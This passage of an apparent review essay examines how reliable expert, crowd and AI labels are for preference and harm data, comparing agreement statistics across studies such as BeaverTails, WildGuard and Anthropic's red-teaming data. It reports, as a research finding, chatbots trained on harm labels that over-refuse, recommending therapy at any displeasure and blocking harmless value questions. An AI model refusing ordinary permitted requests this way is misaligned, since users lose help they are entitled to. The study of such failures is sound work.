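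Experts can also judge correctness instead of giving a preference. Yasunaga and colleagues recruited specialists in mathematics and in each of 30 academic subjects. For part of their benchmark, experts judged only whether a response was fully correct, and the researchers paired the approved responses with incorrect ones they had prepared. These labels depend on the expert being right about the subject, not on which response the expert likes. Two specialists who disagree can look for the error, but two people who disagree about whether a joke is funny have no similar way to settle it.

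Much professional judgement depends on both facts and taste. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored AI-generated business proposals based on patents. Three of the experts came from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. They scored the proposals on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, customer need, market size and competitive advantage. The researchers then tried to get the language model Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce each expert's scores.

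Before any adaptation, the model's score exactly matched one expert's 33.8 percent of the time and another's only 2.3 percent of the time. This suggests that the experts used the scale very differently, although they may have judged different proposals. The researchers then edited the model using each expert's professional background and a few scored examples. Adding the expert's own written criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, or that they described a tidier method than the one they had used. The researchers also tried only one editing technique, which may handle long descriptions badly.

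The match rate also varied with the quality being scored. Averaged over experts and editing steps, it was 36 percent for technical validity, 34 percent for market size and 33 percent for specificity, but only 10 percent for competitive advantage, 6 percent for customer need and 4 percent for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues conclude that judgements are easier to learn when the proposal itself contains the evidence. Market size fits this explanation poorly, because judging it usually requires outside knowledge and the researchers list it among the subjective qualities. The lowest figures may also be weak evidence about subjectivity. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would match an expert 10 percent of the time, so a model that matches only 4 percent of the time is probably using a different part of the scale. A simple correction to its scores might raise the match rate without improving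 its ability to judge innovativeness.

About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, while 25 percent fell by one point and 37.5 percent rose by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores the experts repeated, but all three percentages are multiples of 12.5, so there may have been as few as eight. A one-point change in a score also doesn't necessarily change a preference. An expert who raises two proposals from 5 and 7 to 6 and 8 still prefers the second. The result is a reason to test experts as well as crowd raters for consistency, but it doesn't show how often experts reverse their preferences.

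### Trained readers and popular stories

Nobody can look up which of two stories is better, but readers' choices aren't random. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, EACL 2026) cites psychological research from 1982 in which expert readers agreed closely when they ranked stories and poems. Studies of this kind often report the reliability of the judges' average ranking, which can be high even when any two judges agree only moderately.

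*LitBench* uses the judgement of lay readers. Its stories come from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. To turn votes into preference labels, Fein and colleagues kept stories with at least ten upvotes and paired those whose totals differed by at least 25 percent. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that it could not have won by being visible for longer. The longer story won in 65 percent of these pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

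The researchers trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 others. The best ones picked the more popular story 78 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model from 2025, did so 73 percent of the time without this training. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a surprising twist or a clever joke, while many losing stories felt dry or confusing. These are recognisable literary qualities, but upvotes also reflect the forum's habits, and a story's existing popularity can influence voters.

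A smaller experiment tested whether the reward model's rankings match the preferences of other readers. Fein and colleagues used two OpenAI models to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model selected the highest- and lowest-ranked story for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 crowd raters then read each pair. They preferred the highest-ranked story over the lowest-ranked one only 56.4 percent of the time. The crowd raters may have had different tastes from the forum's readers, or the generated stories may have been too similar to one another or too different from the training stories for the scores to be reliable.

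The overall percentage doesn't show how much readers agreed with each other. It could come from nearly even splits on every pair, or from unanimous votes that went against the reward model on 44 percent of pairs. *LitBench* also doesn't show whether trained writers would choose different stories, because it didn't have them judge the same pairs. If trained writers did choose differently, a developer would have to decide which audience the reward model is for, since a model of a magazine editor's taste could differ from one for popular fiction without either being wrong.

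### AI labellers

AI labellers, a third group, cost much less and agree with each other much more often. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used AI systems to generate Chinese-language prompts from a list of 724 university subjects, collected responses from 65 language models, and had AI labellers compare them. Three PhD students then judged 300 of the pairs. Any two students agreed 77 to 80 percent of the time, any two of the six AI labellers agreed 90 to 96 percent of the time, and a student and an AI labeller agreed 74 to 90 percent of the time.

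The students worked on computer science, so on most of the 724 subjects they were educated lay readers rather than experts. They chose the response they preferred or declared a tie. The AI labellers followed a stricter procedure. They scored each response on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then scored it again with the order reversed, and the researchers averaged the scores. The AI labellers' higher agreement may come partly from this shared checklist and the averaging, and partly from similar training. DeepSeek V2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B agreed on 96 percent of the pairs. If both favour long answers, a vote between them won't correct that bias.

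Jin and colleagues take the agreement between students and AI labellers as a sign that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences, and their figures partly support this. Two of the three students matched every AI labeller more often than they matched either fellow student, as one would expect if the AI labellers usually picked the more popular response. The students agreed with one another 78 percent of the time on average. By the formula given earlier, a labeller that always picked the popular response would match a student between 78 and 88 percent of the time, ignoring ties. The AI labellers averaged 83 percent. They seem to be good at predicting what these students preferred, but the comparison can't show whether the preferred answers on law or medicine were correct.

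AI labellers may also agree more with the crowd than with experts. Jha had three open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google, judge samples of MultiPref pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. On pairs where a model gave the same verdict both times, it matched the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than the experts' majority. Across all pairs, the difference shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and the confidence intervals for two models reached zero.

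Jha at first favoured the explanation that the crowd's labels contain less random noise than the experts', so any competent judge will match them more often. This predicted that the steadiest models would lean furthest towards the crowd, but they leaned least, so Jha withdrew it. Another possible explanation is that the makers of these models trained them on preferences from paid crowd raters, but Jha could not test this without knowing where the training data came from. If this is right, a developer who replaces crowd raters with AI labellers gets the crowd's preferences at a lower price, but still needs experts to catch errors that the crowd misses.

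How the task was presented affected the models more than the choice of human group did. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the verdict on 24 to 45 percent of the pairs. In another test, when only the answer format changed, one model gave the same answer on just 47 percent of 500 items. An AI labeller can therefore agree closely with other AI systems under one set of instructions but give different labels when the instructions change.

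Some developers combine human and AI labellers. MultiPref comes from a project on deciding which pairs to send to people and which to an AI system. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also combined the two, and a small team of annotators was enough to produce strong reward models. The results don't show how much the human labels contributed, because that would require comparing the same pipeline with and without them.

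### Do expert labels train a better reward model?

The most direct experiment would be to train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowd's labels for the same pairs. Each model is likely to do best on test labels from the group that trained it, so the choice of test labels could decide which model scores higher. A fair comparison would test both models on both groups' labels and on questions with known answers. Jha suspects that reward models inherit the differences between the groups in MultiPref, but did not train any.

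InstructGPT offers a baseline for testing whether a reward model trained on experts' labels also predicts the crowd's choices. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters whose labels they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time and those of the new raters 69.6 percent of the time. Accuracy fell by about 3 points even though one company had hired all the contractors for the same work. A 3-point drop between experts and the crowd would therefore not by itself show that expertise had made the difference.

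Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters with lower agreement rates did not improve their summarisation reward model. Leaving out low-confidence labels made it less accurate, so those labels evidently contained useful information. If experts differ from the crowd only in making fewer slips, a developer may do better to buy more crowd labels. Expert labels help more when most of the crowd makes the same mistake, as with the confident but wrong painkiller dose.

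A developer can also try to identify the better raters from the labels themselves. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a reliability score for each of MultiPref's 227 raters while training a chatbot directly on their preferences. Most raters scored as reliable, and a smaller group received less weight. The resulting chatbots did better on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test, than those trained with ordinary DPO. The results don't show whether the raters with less weight were mostly experts or crowd raters. If reliability scores depend on how well a rater's labels fit the overall pattern, a lone expert could also score as low as a careless rater, since both often disagree with the majority.

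The difference in price is large. Yasunaga and colleagues paid experts 250 dollars an hour. At that rate, 70 cents, the highest estimate for a human-labelled pair in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, buys about ten seconds of work, which is too little to read two long answers, let alone check them. The tasks were different, so these figures don't give a price ratio for labels of equal quality.

The cost of a usable label also depends on how many labels the developer discards. Yasunaga and colleagues recorded unanimous verdicts on correctness for 61 percent of items before they rewrote their instructions and 75 percent afterwards. At those rates, a developer who had three experts judge each item and kept only unanimous verdicts would pay for about 4.9 judgements per usable label under the old instructions and 4 under the new ones, a saving of nearly a fifth.

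## Are harm labels more reliable than preference labels?

Expert judgements are easiest to justify when a wrong label could get someone hurt. A harm label is a judgement that a text is harmful or safe, or that it is the more harmful of two. In practice, agreement on harm depends heavily on the question that raters answer, though harm labels might seem more reliable than preference labels. Nearly everyone would say that a chatbot shouldn't help a user poison a neighbour, while people can reasonably differ over which of two poems is better.

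### Drawing a line and ranking two responses

An absolute harm label records whether a response is harmful, while a comparative one records which of two responses is more harmful. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car, and one response refuses while the other suggests calling a locksmith. Raters will probably mark both as safe, but they may split evenly if they have to pick the more harmful one. If the responses are instead a mild insult and a vicious one, raters will agree on which is worse but may disagree about whether the mild one is harmful. Absolute labels therefore produce more agreement when most responses are clearly safe or clearly harmful, and comparative labels do when the two responses differ greatly in harm.

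Raters may judge harm by a written policy or by their own sense of it. They need to know whether to judge the user's prompt, the response or the whole exchange. For example, the response "You should never do that" is good advice if the user asked about drink-driving, but dangerous if they asked about seeing a doctor for chest pain.

Most responses in ordinary use are safe, so the "harmful" label is rare, and a rare label can lower kappa even when raters are just as careful. Researchers usually avoid this problem by collecting provocative prompts, which make harmful responses common.

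### Anthropic's data, BeaverTails and WildGuard

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparative labels. Crowd raters chatted with a language model and saw two responses at each turn. For helpfulness, they chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic let the raters decide what "harmful" meant and checked the quality of their writing instead of their agreement. Its researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowd on about 63 percent of them.

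This figure measures agreement on both tasks together rather than on harm alone, because the sample came from a test set that mixed them. If the sample had the same mix as the full data, only about 100 of the comparisons concerned harm. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was unusually hard, since their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But they had already left out comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement.

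A second Anthropic project used absolute ratings. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowd workers made almost 39,000 attempts to get a chatbot to behave badly and rated the success of their own attempts from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of these conversations on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa for the reviewers and the original worker together was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, counting a 3 or 4 as a success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker.

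The first increase comes partly from the statistic, because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. The second suggests that the workers who made the attacks judged them differently from outsiders. If kappa is roughly an average over pairs of raters, those workers had a kappa of about 0.43 with the reviewers. The workers knew what they had been trying to do, and they may have wanted to report success.

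For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected absolute and comparative labels on answers to provocative questions, mostly from the Anthropic project. More than 70 crowd workers first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, and marked the exchange as safe only if it raised no risk in any category. They then ranked several answers to the same question, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

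The written instructions decide many cases that intuition would leave open. Raters should judge whether the answer removes the risk in the question, so a firm rebuttal to a hateful question counts as safe. A wrong answer about what happened on January 6 also counts as safe, because false statements are harmful under the instructions only when they concern safety, law or morality. Raters ranking answers for harmlessness should place a refusal that explains the law above a bare refusal. They must ignore law and morality when ranking for helpfulness, so a more detailed plan for a crime ranks higher.

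*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a project to build a filter for harmful content, had three annotators judge each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs. They answered whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal, with "unsure" as an option. The project used the majority answer and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed.

| Source | What raters judged | Raters per item | Statistic | Agreement |
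|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | The more helpful or more harmful of two responses | One crowd rater, compared with researchers | Raw agreement | About 63% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success of an attack, from 0 to 4 | Three reviewers and the original worker | Fleiss's kappa | 0.32 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success of an attack, yes or no | Three reviewers | Fleiss's kappa | 0.55 |
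| Ji and colleagues | Safe or unsafe | 3.34 on average | Raw agreement | 81.68% |
| Ji and colleagues | The less harmful of two responses | Not stated for rankings | Raw agreement | 60.91% |
| Ji and colleagues | The more helpful of two responses | Not stated for rankings | Raw agreement | 62.39% |
| Rao and colleagues | Prompt harmful or not | Three | Fleiss's kappa | 0.55 |
| Rao and colleagues | Response harmful or not | Three | Fleiss's kappa | 0.50 |
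| Rao and colleagues | Response a refusal or not | Three | Fleiss's kappa | 0.72 |

Comparisons are safer within one project, because the table mixes percentages with kappas, and even rows with the same statistic describe different items. In WildGuard, annotators agreed more about refusals than about harm, probably because a refusal is visible in the text, while harm depends on what a reader might do with it. The researchers used GPT-4 to label their training data. On a sample of 500 items, it matched the annotators' majority for 95 percent of refusal labels and 92 percent of prompt labels, but only 82 percent of labels for harmful responses.

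Rao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check their test labels, and inspected the items where it disagreed with the annotators. This check would miss any mistake that GPT-4 and the annotators share, because nobody inspects the items where they agree.

### The same project, two questions about harm

In BeaverTails, which offers the most direct evidence on this question, harm labels were more reliable than helpfulness labels only when raters classified an exchange as safe or unsafe. Raters agreed on that classification 82 percent of the time, but they agreed on which of two answers was less harmful only 61 percent of the time, slightly less often than on which was more helpful. Chance agreement explains little of the gap between 82 and 61 percent. About 55 percent of the exchanges were unsafe, so the safety labels have a kappa of about 0.63. If raters chose the first and second answers equally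 often, kappa is about 0.22 for the harmlessness ranking and 0.25 for the helpfulness ranking.

The low agreement on the harmlessness ranking is more surprising than it looks, because raters saw the safety labels from the first stage and had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. Suppose one pair in five contained a safe and an unsafe answer, and everyone worked from the same safety labels. Raters would automatically agree on those pairs, and their agreement on the rest would be about 51 percent, hardly better than chance. Agreement on the rest could be higher, because different raters may have worked from different safety labels.

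One reason for the difference is that the same small language model wrote all the answers to a question in the smaller, first release, so many pairs were probably similar in quality. The safe-or-unsafe question also had more detailed rules. In the first two weeks, raters had judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and they often disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question. Splitting the task into two steps and adding the 14 categories raised agreement in quality checks by about 15 percent, according to Ji and colleagues. As with other revised instructions, higher agreement doesn't show that raters who follow the policy identify harm correctly.

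The 82 percent agreement also comes from a set in which more than half of the exchanges were unsafe. Raters who misjudged 10.2 percent of both the safe and the unsafe exchanges would agree this often. If only 2 percent of exchanges were unsafe, the same raters would still agree 82 percent of the time, but kappa would fall to about 0.12 and most of their flags would be false alarms. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than provocative ones, so the real decline would be smaller.

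### Training on both kinds of harm label

Ji and colleagues trained a separate model on the harm labels and called its output a cost, which is higher for more harmful text. For each pair of responses, A and B, the loss combines the comparison with the two absolute labels:

Loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s(A) × C(A)) − log σ(s(B) × C(B))

Here C is the cost, and s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which has no fixed zero point. The other terms set one by pushing the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. For example, if a response has a cost of 2, its term is 0.13 if raters labeled it unsafe and 2.13 if they labeled it safe.

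A zero point lets a developer set a limit on harm instead of combining harm and helpfulness into one score. The researchers trained a chatbot to maximise a helpfulness reward minus λ times the cost. λ rises while the average cost is above zero, which increases the penalty for harmful responses until the chatbot produces fewer of them.

GPT-4 judged this chatbot better than the original model 86 percent of the time on helpfulness and 83 percent on harmlessness. When the researchers replaced the cost model with 14 yes-or-no classifiers, the better version scored 74 and 65 percent. A chatbot trained on a single ranking that combined helpfulness and harmlessness scored 65 and 69 percent. The harmlessness rankings therefore seem to have been useful even though raters agreed on them only 61 percent of the time. The evidence is indirect, because the classifiers differed from the cost model in other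 ways and the researchers measured agreement on a larger release of the data than they used for training.

The cost model correctly predicted whether a response was safe or unsafe 95.6 percent of the time on test data from the smaller release, in which each exchange had one rater. By the formula given earlier, agreement of 81.68 percent would allow an accuracy of at most 89.8 percent, so the labels in the smaller release must have been more predictable than those in the larger one. This could be because the quality control department rechecked the labels, or because some responses appeared in both training and test pairs.

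### Scores and choices on the same items

BeaverTails used different instructions for its absolute and comparative labels, so its results can't isolate the effect of format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, kept the items and raters the same for both formats. They used 720 items from Anthropic's data, split evenly between the helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Thirty-three people taking a graduate computer science course scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses or said that neither was better. Two people judged each item in both formats.

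Raters scored "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined. One rater could therefore give a refusal a 5 for being safe while another gave it a 1 for being unhelpful. The results concern question format and don't measure agreement on harm.

Agreement was about the same in both formats. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices that included strength of preference. Two raters agreed on 59 percent of items when they chose directly, and on 54 percent when the researchers inferred each rater's preference from their two scores. This is evidence against the common assumption that people find it easier to compare responses than to score them.

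The preference implied by a rater's scores matched the same rater's direct choice on only 60 percent of items. By this measure, changing the format altered almost as many answers as changing the rater did. The difference is larger when measured by kappa, which was 0.50 for one rater across formats and about 0.40 for two raters within a format.

The two formats also produced different lists of ambiguous items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two lists was 0.25, where 1 means the lists are identical. Unrelated lists of this size would have an overlap of about 0.11 to 0.15, depending on how one counts pairs with two separate scores. They conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

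Two raters per item can't fully support that conclusion. If one rater in five dissents on an item, a random pair of raters will split on it 32 percent of the time, so the list of contested items would change even if the format stayed the same. The study didn't repeat either format, so it can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary variation in ratings. It does give developers a reason not to discard an item as inherently ambiguous because two people disagreed about it once.

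After the researchers removed ambiguous items, kappa between raters rose above 0.6 in both formats, but raters' scores matched their own choices only 62 percent of the time, up from 60 percent. A filtered dataset can therefore look reliable even though its labels still depend on whether the researchers asked for scores or choices.

### When the scale produces the disagreement

More recent studies of harm labels report anything from low to nearly perfect agreement. For *Code Red!* (2025), three of the researchers labelled 1,000 responses to programming requests on a four-level harm scale, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95. Before they began, they had discussed and expanded the definitions and chosen examples. Many of their disagreements came from someone overlooking a short warning in a long response. The result shows that people can apply a shared definition of harm very consistently, though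 these raters had helped to write it.

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants rated responses from 0 to 4, and the researchers excluded participants' ratings of responses to their own prompts. Alpha was 0.80 overall but ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o. Raters most often disagreed between 0 (a complete refusal) and 1 (a harmless reply that engages with the request), so in these cases they agreed that the response did no harm.

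*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude models and GPT-5. Ratings of their responses had low alpha but high AC2, a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit for near matches. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Disagreements about Mistral's models were larger and more worrying, because one rater saw serious harm where another saw little. When nearly all of a chatbot's responses are safe, raters have few clear differences to agree on, so alpha may fall as the chatbot becomes safer. A table of how often raters gave each pair of labels to the same response would show whether the disagreements are large enough to matter.

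### Who can recognise the harm?

Most raters can't recognise some harms. Ganguli and colleagues point out that their workers may not have known enough to judge a response about making a bomb or methamphetamine. A rater without that knowledge can be alarmed by a useless recipe or mistake a working one for ordinary chemistry, and adding more raters doesn't help if none of them can tell the difference. The researchers suggest bringing in specialist organisations and letting workers mark conversations that need expertise. They did neither in this study, so their kappas don't measure how crowd judgements of such responses compare with expert ones.

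The 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd raters doesn't show whether crowd raters judge harm correctly, because the researchers aren't necessarily experts in weapons, medicine or abuse. A fair test would have specialists and crowd raters label the same responses, and would also check the facts those labels depend on, such as whether a recipe in a response works.

Other harms are easier to see for the people they affect. Suppose one person in ten belongs to a group that would recognise a phrase as an insult, and nobody else would. With five randomly chosen raters, there is a 59 percent chance that none belongs to the group and less than a 1 percent chance that three or more do. A majority vote will almost always label the phrase harmless, often unanimously.

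Crowds are often less varied than a random sample. Of the 115 red-teaming workers who answered a survey about their backgrounds, 94 were white, 10 were Black and one was Hispanic. Anthropic collected the data anonymously and couldn't test whether background affected the attacks. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the BeaverTails raters had similar cultural backgrounds, so some of their agreement may come from shared assumptions, especially in categories such as politics and offensive language.

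### What a wrong label costs

A wrong harm label can have more serious effects than a wrong preference label. If a rater prefers the slightly worse of two soup recipes, the chatbot may learn to write slightly worse recipes. If raters mark instructions for stalking someone as safe, the chatbot may learn to provide them. If they mark a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process as violent, the chatbot may refuse a harmless request. Rao and colleagues use the Python example to explain why they labelled refusals separately. A refusal and a correct answer are both harmless, so harm labels alone would not show that the refusal was a mistake.

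A preference label can also decide a question of harm. When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness even if a user requested something potentially harmful, which favours responses that comply. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness labels, and vice versa. A developer who uses helpfulness labels for dangerous requests therefore needs separate harm labels to counteract the helpfulness labels.

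Correct labels can cause excessive refusal too. Early versions of Anthropic's chatbot recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the data. Raters always picked the more harmful response, so the conversations moved towards worse behaviour and the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A flat refusal was enough to get a very high score. The researchers reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts. They also planned to have raters pick the best response instead, although in early trials some raters found it confusing to provoke harm and choose the least harmful reply.

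### Majority votes and vetoes

A majority vote treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad. It works poorly when a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, or when only a few raters can recognise the harm. One alternative is a veto, where a single objection is enough to label a response harmful. The usual criticism is that somebody will object to almost anything, so a chatbot trained on such labels will refuse too much.

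A numerical example illustrates both arguments. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful in ways that are hard to see. Five raters judge every response, and their mistakes are independent. Each rater notices a given harm 30 percent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless response 5 percent of the time.

| Flags needed out of five | Harmful responses caught (of 50) | Harmless responses flagged (of 950) |
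|---|---|---|
| Three (majority) | 8 | 1 |
| Two | 24 | 21 |
| One (veto) | 42 | 215 |

The majority rule misses 42 of the 50 harmful responses. The veto misses 8, but about five of every six responses it flags are harmless. If a missed harm is as bad as a false alarm, the majority rule is best. Requiring two flags becomes best once a missed harm is about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and the veto becomes best once it is about 11 times as bad. A developer could therefore use the veto for instructions on making a nerve agent but not for rude jokes.

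The veto also becomes stricter as a project adds raters. With these error rates, five raters would flag 23 percent of harmless responses and 20 raters would flag 64 percent. A project that collected more votes to improve its measurements would therefore make its chatbot more likely to refuse. A rule based on the share of raters who object avoids this, but it can again overlook a small group.

Kraus and Kroll describe a company's choice between a lenient and a strict filter for a chatbot. On 7,795 questions that people wrote about values or controversial topics, the lenient filter blocked 87 and the strict one 1,052. The researchers showed 80 crowd raters a sample of 50 questions that only the strict filter had blocked, with about 16 raters per question. Alpha was just 0.21, but most answers favoured the strict filter, and the researchers recommended it.

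Low agreement didn't prevent a decision here, because 16 votes per question gave a fair picture of where opinion leaned. The labels are a weak measure of harm because raters judged whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer, and harmless questions can call for one too. For example, someone who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat wants a discussion of values, which the strict filter might block.

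A developer can also treat an objection as a reason to review the response again, not as the final label. Raters for BeaverTails could report a safety label they thought was wrong, and the research team then re-evaluated the comparisons involving that response. In the example with five raters, a specialist who reviewed every response with at least one flag would see about 257 of the 1,000. A reliable specialist would clear the 215 harmless ones and confirm the 42 harmful ones. The other 8 harmful responses would still pass as safe because none of the five raters flagged them.

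## How does genre affect agreement?

Raters' judgments of whether a sentence is harmful can depend on its genre. "I know where you live" is a threat in a private message and a routine line in a thriller. Agreement about preferences may also depend on genre, since people might agree on which of two recipes is clearer but not on which of two poems is better. A developer who knew which genres had low agreement could collect more votes for them or ask raters a different question. But few projects have measured agreement by genre, and when the figures differ, the genres usually differ in several other ways, so genre itself may not be the cause.

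### Two story collections, two rules

The collections that Frazier and colleagues labelled in 2019 seem directly comparable. Five crowd workers judged whether each event was normative, and the researchers then kept 555 of 900 plot points from *Plotto* (62 percent) and 445 of 800 science fiction events (56 percent). Raters therefore appear to agree slightly more about *Plotto*.

The two collections had different rules, however. A *Plotto* item could have one dissenting vote out of five, while a single dissenting vote was enough to remove a science fiction item. To compare them, suppose that every vote has the same probability p of falling on the side that most raters would choose, and that votes are independent. The share of science fiction items with no dissenter is then:

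p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵ = 0.556

The share of *Plotto* items with at most one dissenter is:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 5p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)⁵ = 0.617

The terms that begin with a low power of p cover the rare cases in which the five workers happen to favour the less popular side. Solving each equation reverses the order of the collections.

| | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenting votes allowed | One | None |
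| Items kept | 62% | 56% |
| Value of p | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Implied agreement between two raters | 61% | 80% |
| Items that would survive the other collection's rule | 21% | 90% |

This difference is about 20 points if all items are equally contentious. If raters are instead unanimous on some items and evenly divided on the rest, the same retention rates imply agreement of 69 percent for *Plotto* and 76 percent for science fiction, a gap of only 7 points.

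The order is more secure. At most 62 percent of the *Plotto* items had a unanimous vote, because the 555 items kept include those with one dissenter. For *Plotto* to match the science fiction collection's 56 percent, at least 501 of the 555 would have to be unanimous. That is possible only if four-to-one votes were unusually rare.

The reversal also depends on the wording of one sentence. Frazier and colleagues describe the science fiction procedure as similar to the one for *Plotto*, and then say that they discarded items with "at least one" dissenting vote. If they meant "more than one", the same rule applied to both collections, p for science fiction would be about 0.70, and *Plotto* would keep its small lead.

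Even if the stated rules are right, the higher agreement may have little to do with science fiction. The researchers started with 4,592 science fiction sentences and kept those that described something a character does. They split any sentence that contained both normative and non-normative behaviour into separate events. This removes a source of disagreement, since one worker might judge a rescue and another the theft in the same sentence that made it possible. For *Plotto*, they removed overtly racist or misogynistic plot points but don't report splitting the rest. They also told workers to judge science fiction by the standards of its own universe, but gave no equivalent instruction for *Plotto*.

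### What classifier accuracy can show

BERT reached 87.4 percent accuracy after training on the science fiction collection and 83.8 percent after training on *Plotto*. The test items had passed through different filters, which alone could account for most of the gap, so the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that norms are clearer in science fiction. If p is 0.73, about 3 percent of the *Plotto* labels that survive the filter contradict what most raters would say. Almost none of the science fiction labels do.

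Accuracy also depends on the model used as the classifier. Frazier and colleagues tested a second language model, XLNet, after training it only on the comic *Goofus & Gallant*. It matched 54.3 percent of the *Plotto* labels and 73.1 percent of the science fiction labels. BERT, with the same training, had matched 74.1 percent of the *Plotto* labels and 65.0 percent of the science fiction labels. Both models were tested against the same labels, so the raters' agreement can't explain why XLNet did worse on *Plotto* while BERT did worse on science fiction.

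The classifier trained on the comic transferred poorly to ROCStories, although both are about everyday life, so Peng and colleagues trained a new one. They also compared the classifiers with the majority vote of crowd workers on sentences that GPT-2 had written in the style of each collection.

| Collection | Match with labels on original sentences | Match with the majority on generated sentences |
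|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| *Plotto* | 89.7% | 81.3% |
| Science fiction | 87.5% | 82.1% |

ROCStories ranks first in both columns. Its lead over *Plotto* on generated sentences is uncertain, because each figure comes from about 100 sentences and a 9-point gap could just about arise by chance. The classifiers for *Plotto* and science fiction were also trained on the comic first, and may have kept its standard of good behaviour.

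None of these percentages measures agreement between raters. A classifier can match a majority vote much more often than two raters match each other. With three votes per sentence, a 91 percent match is possible even if any two raters agree on only 69 percent of sentences. The ROCStories result is therefore compatible with ordinary agreement. It does show that a classifier can learn what the majority thinks about everyday stories, which matters to a developer.

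### Can raters tell which genre they are reading?

To compare genres, someone must first sort the texts by genre. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) tested how consistently people do this. They hired 12 people with university degrees and showed them English texts from 11 sources, including fiction, interviews, textbooks and video blogs. Three of them chose a genre for each text. The guidelines briefly described the sources but left most of the decision to intuition, and the researchers did not train the annotators to agree. They treated the source of each text as the correct answer.

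Annotators identified the genre of text shown either as single sentences or in passages of five sentences. With single sentences, Fleiss's kappa was 0.53 and the majority chose the right genre 68 percent of the time. With passages, kappa rose to 0.66 and the majority was right 81 percent of the time. This is a fair test of context because the same corpus appeared in both forms and the researchers arranged for different people to see a sentence alone and in its passage.

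Some unanimous answers were wrong. All three annotators labeled the question "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from fiction. Their guess was reasonable, since the sentence is dialogue and nothing in it marks it as fiction. Even when shown five sentences, annotators often confused academic writing, biographies and textbooks with one another.

More context doesn't always raise agreement. The annotators also assigned each text a subject from a library classification. With 10 broad subjects, kappa was 0.52 for both sentences and passages. With 100 narrower ones, it fell from 0.42 for sentences to 0.38 for passages. Barrett and colleagues explain that annotators often agreed that a lone sentence had no topic. Once they had read enough to see a topic, they had to choose one of many and chose differently, so kappa was lower even though the labels were more informative.

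These results are about naming genres, so they don't show whether people agree more about the quality of interviews than of textbooks. They show what can go wrong when a developer sorts prompts into genres by reading a line or two. Suppose raters agree on 80 percent of pairs in one genre and 60 percent in another, and the two genres have the same number of pairs. If the developer puts 19 percent of the pairs from each genre in the wrong group, the measured agreement becomes about 76 and 64 percent. If 32 percent are in the wrong group, it becomes about 74 and 66 percent, and most of the real difference disappears.

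### Genres in preference data

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset that seems best suited to this question. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight genres, from poetry and fiction to advertising and functional documents. The researchers removed responses with serious errors of fact or grammar so that the remaining differences would be matters of taste. Eleven annotators, who had experience judging creative writing and eight hours of training, then scored the responses from 0 to 3.

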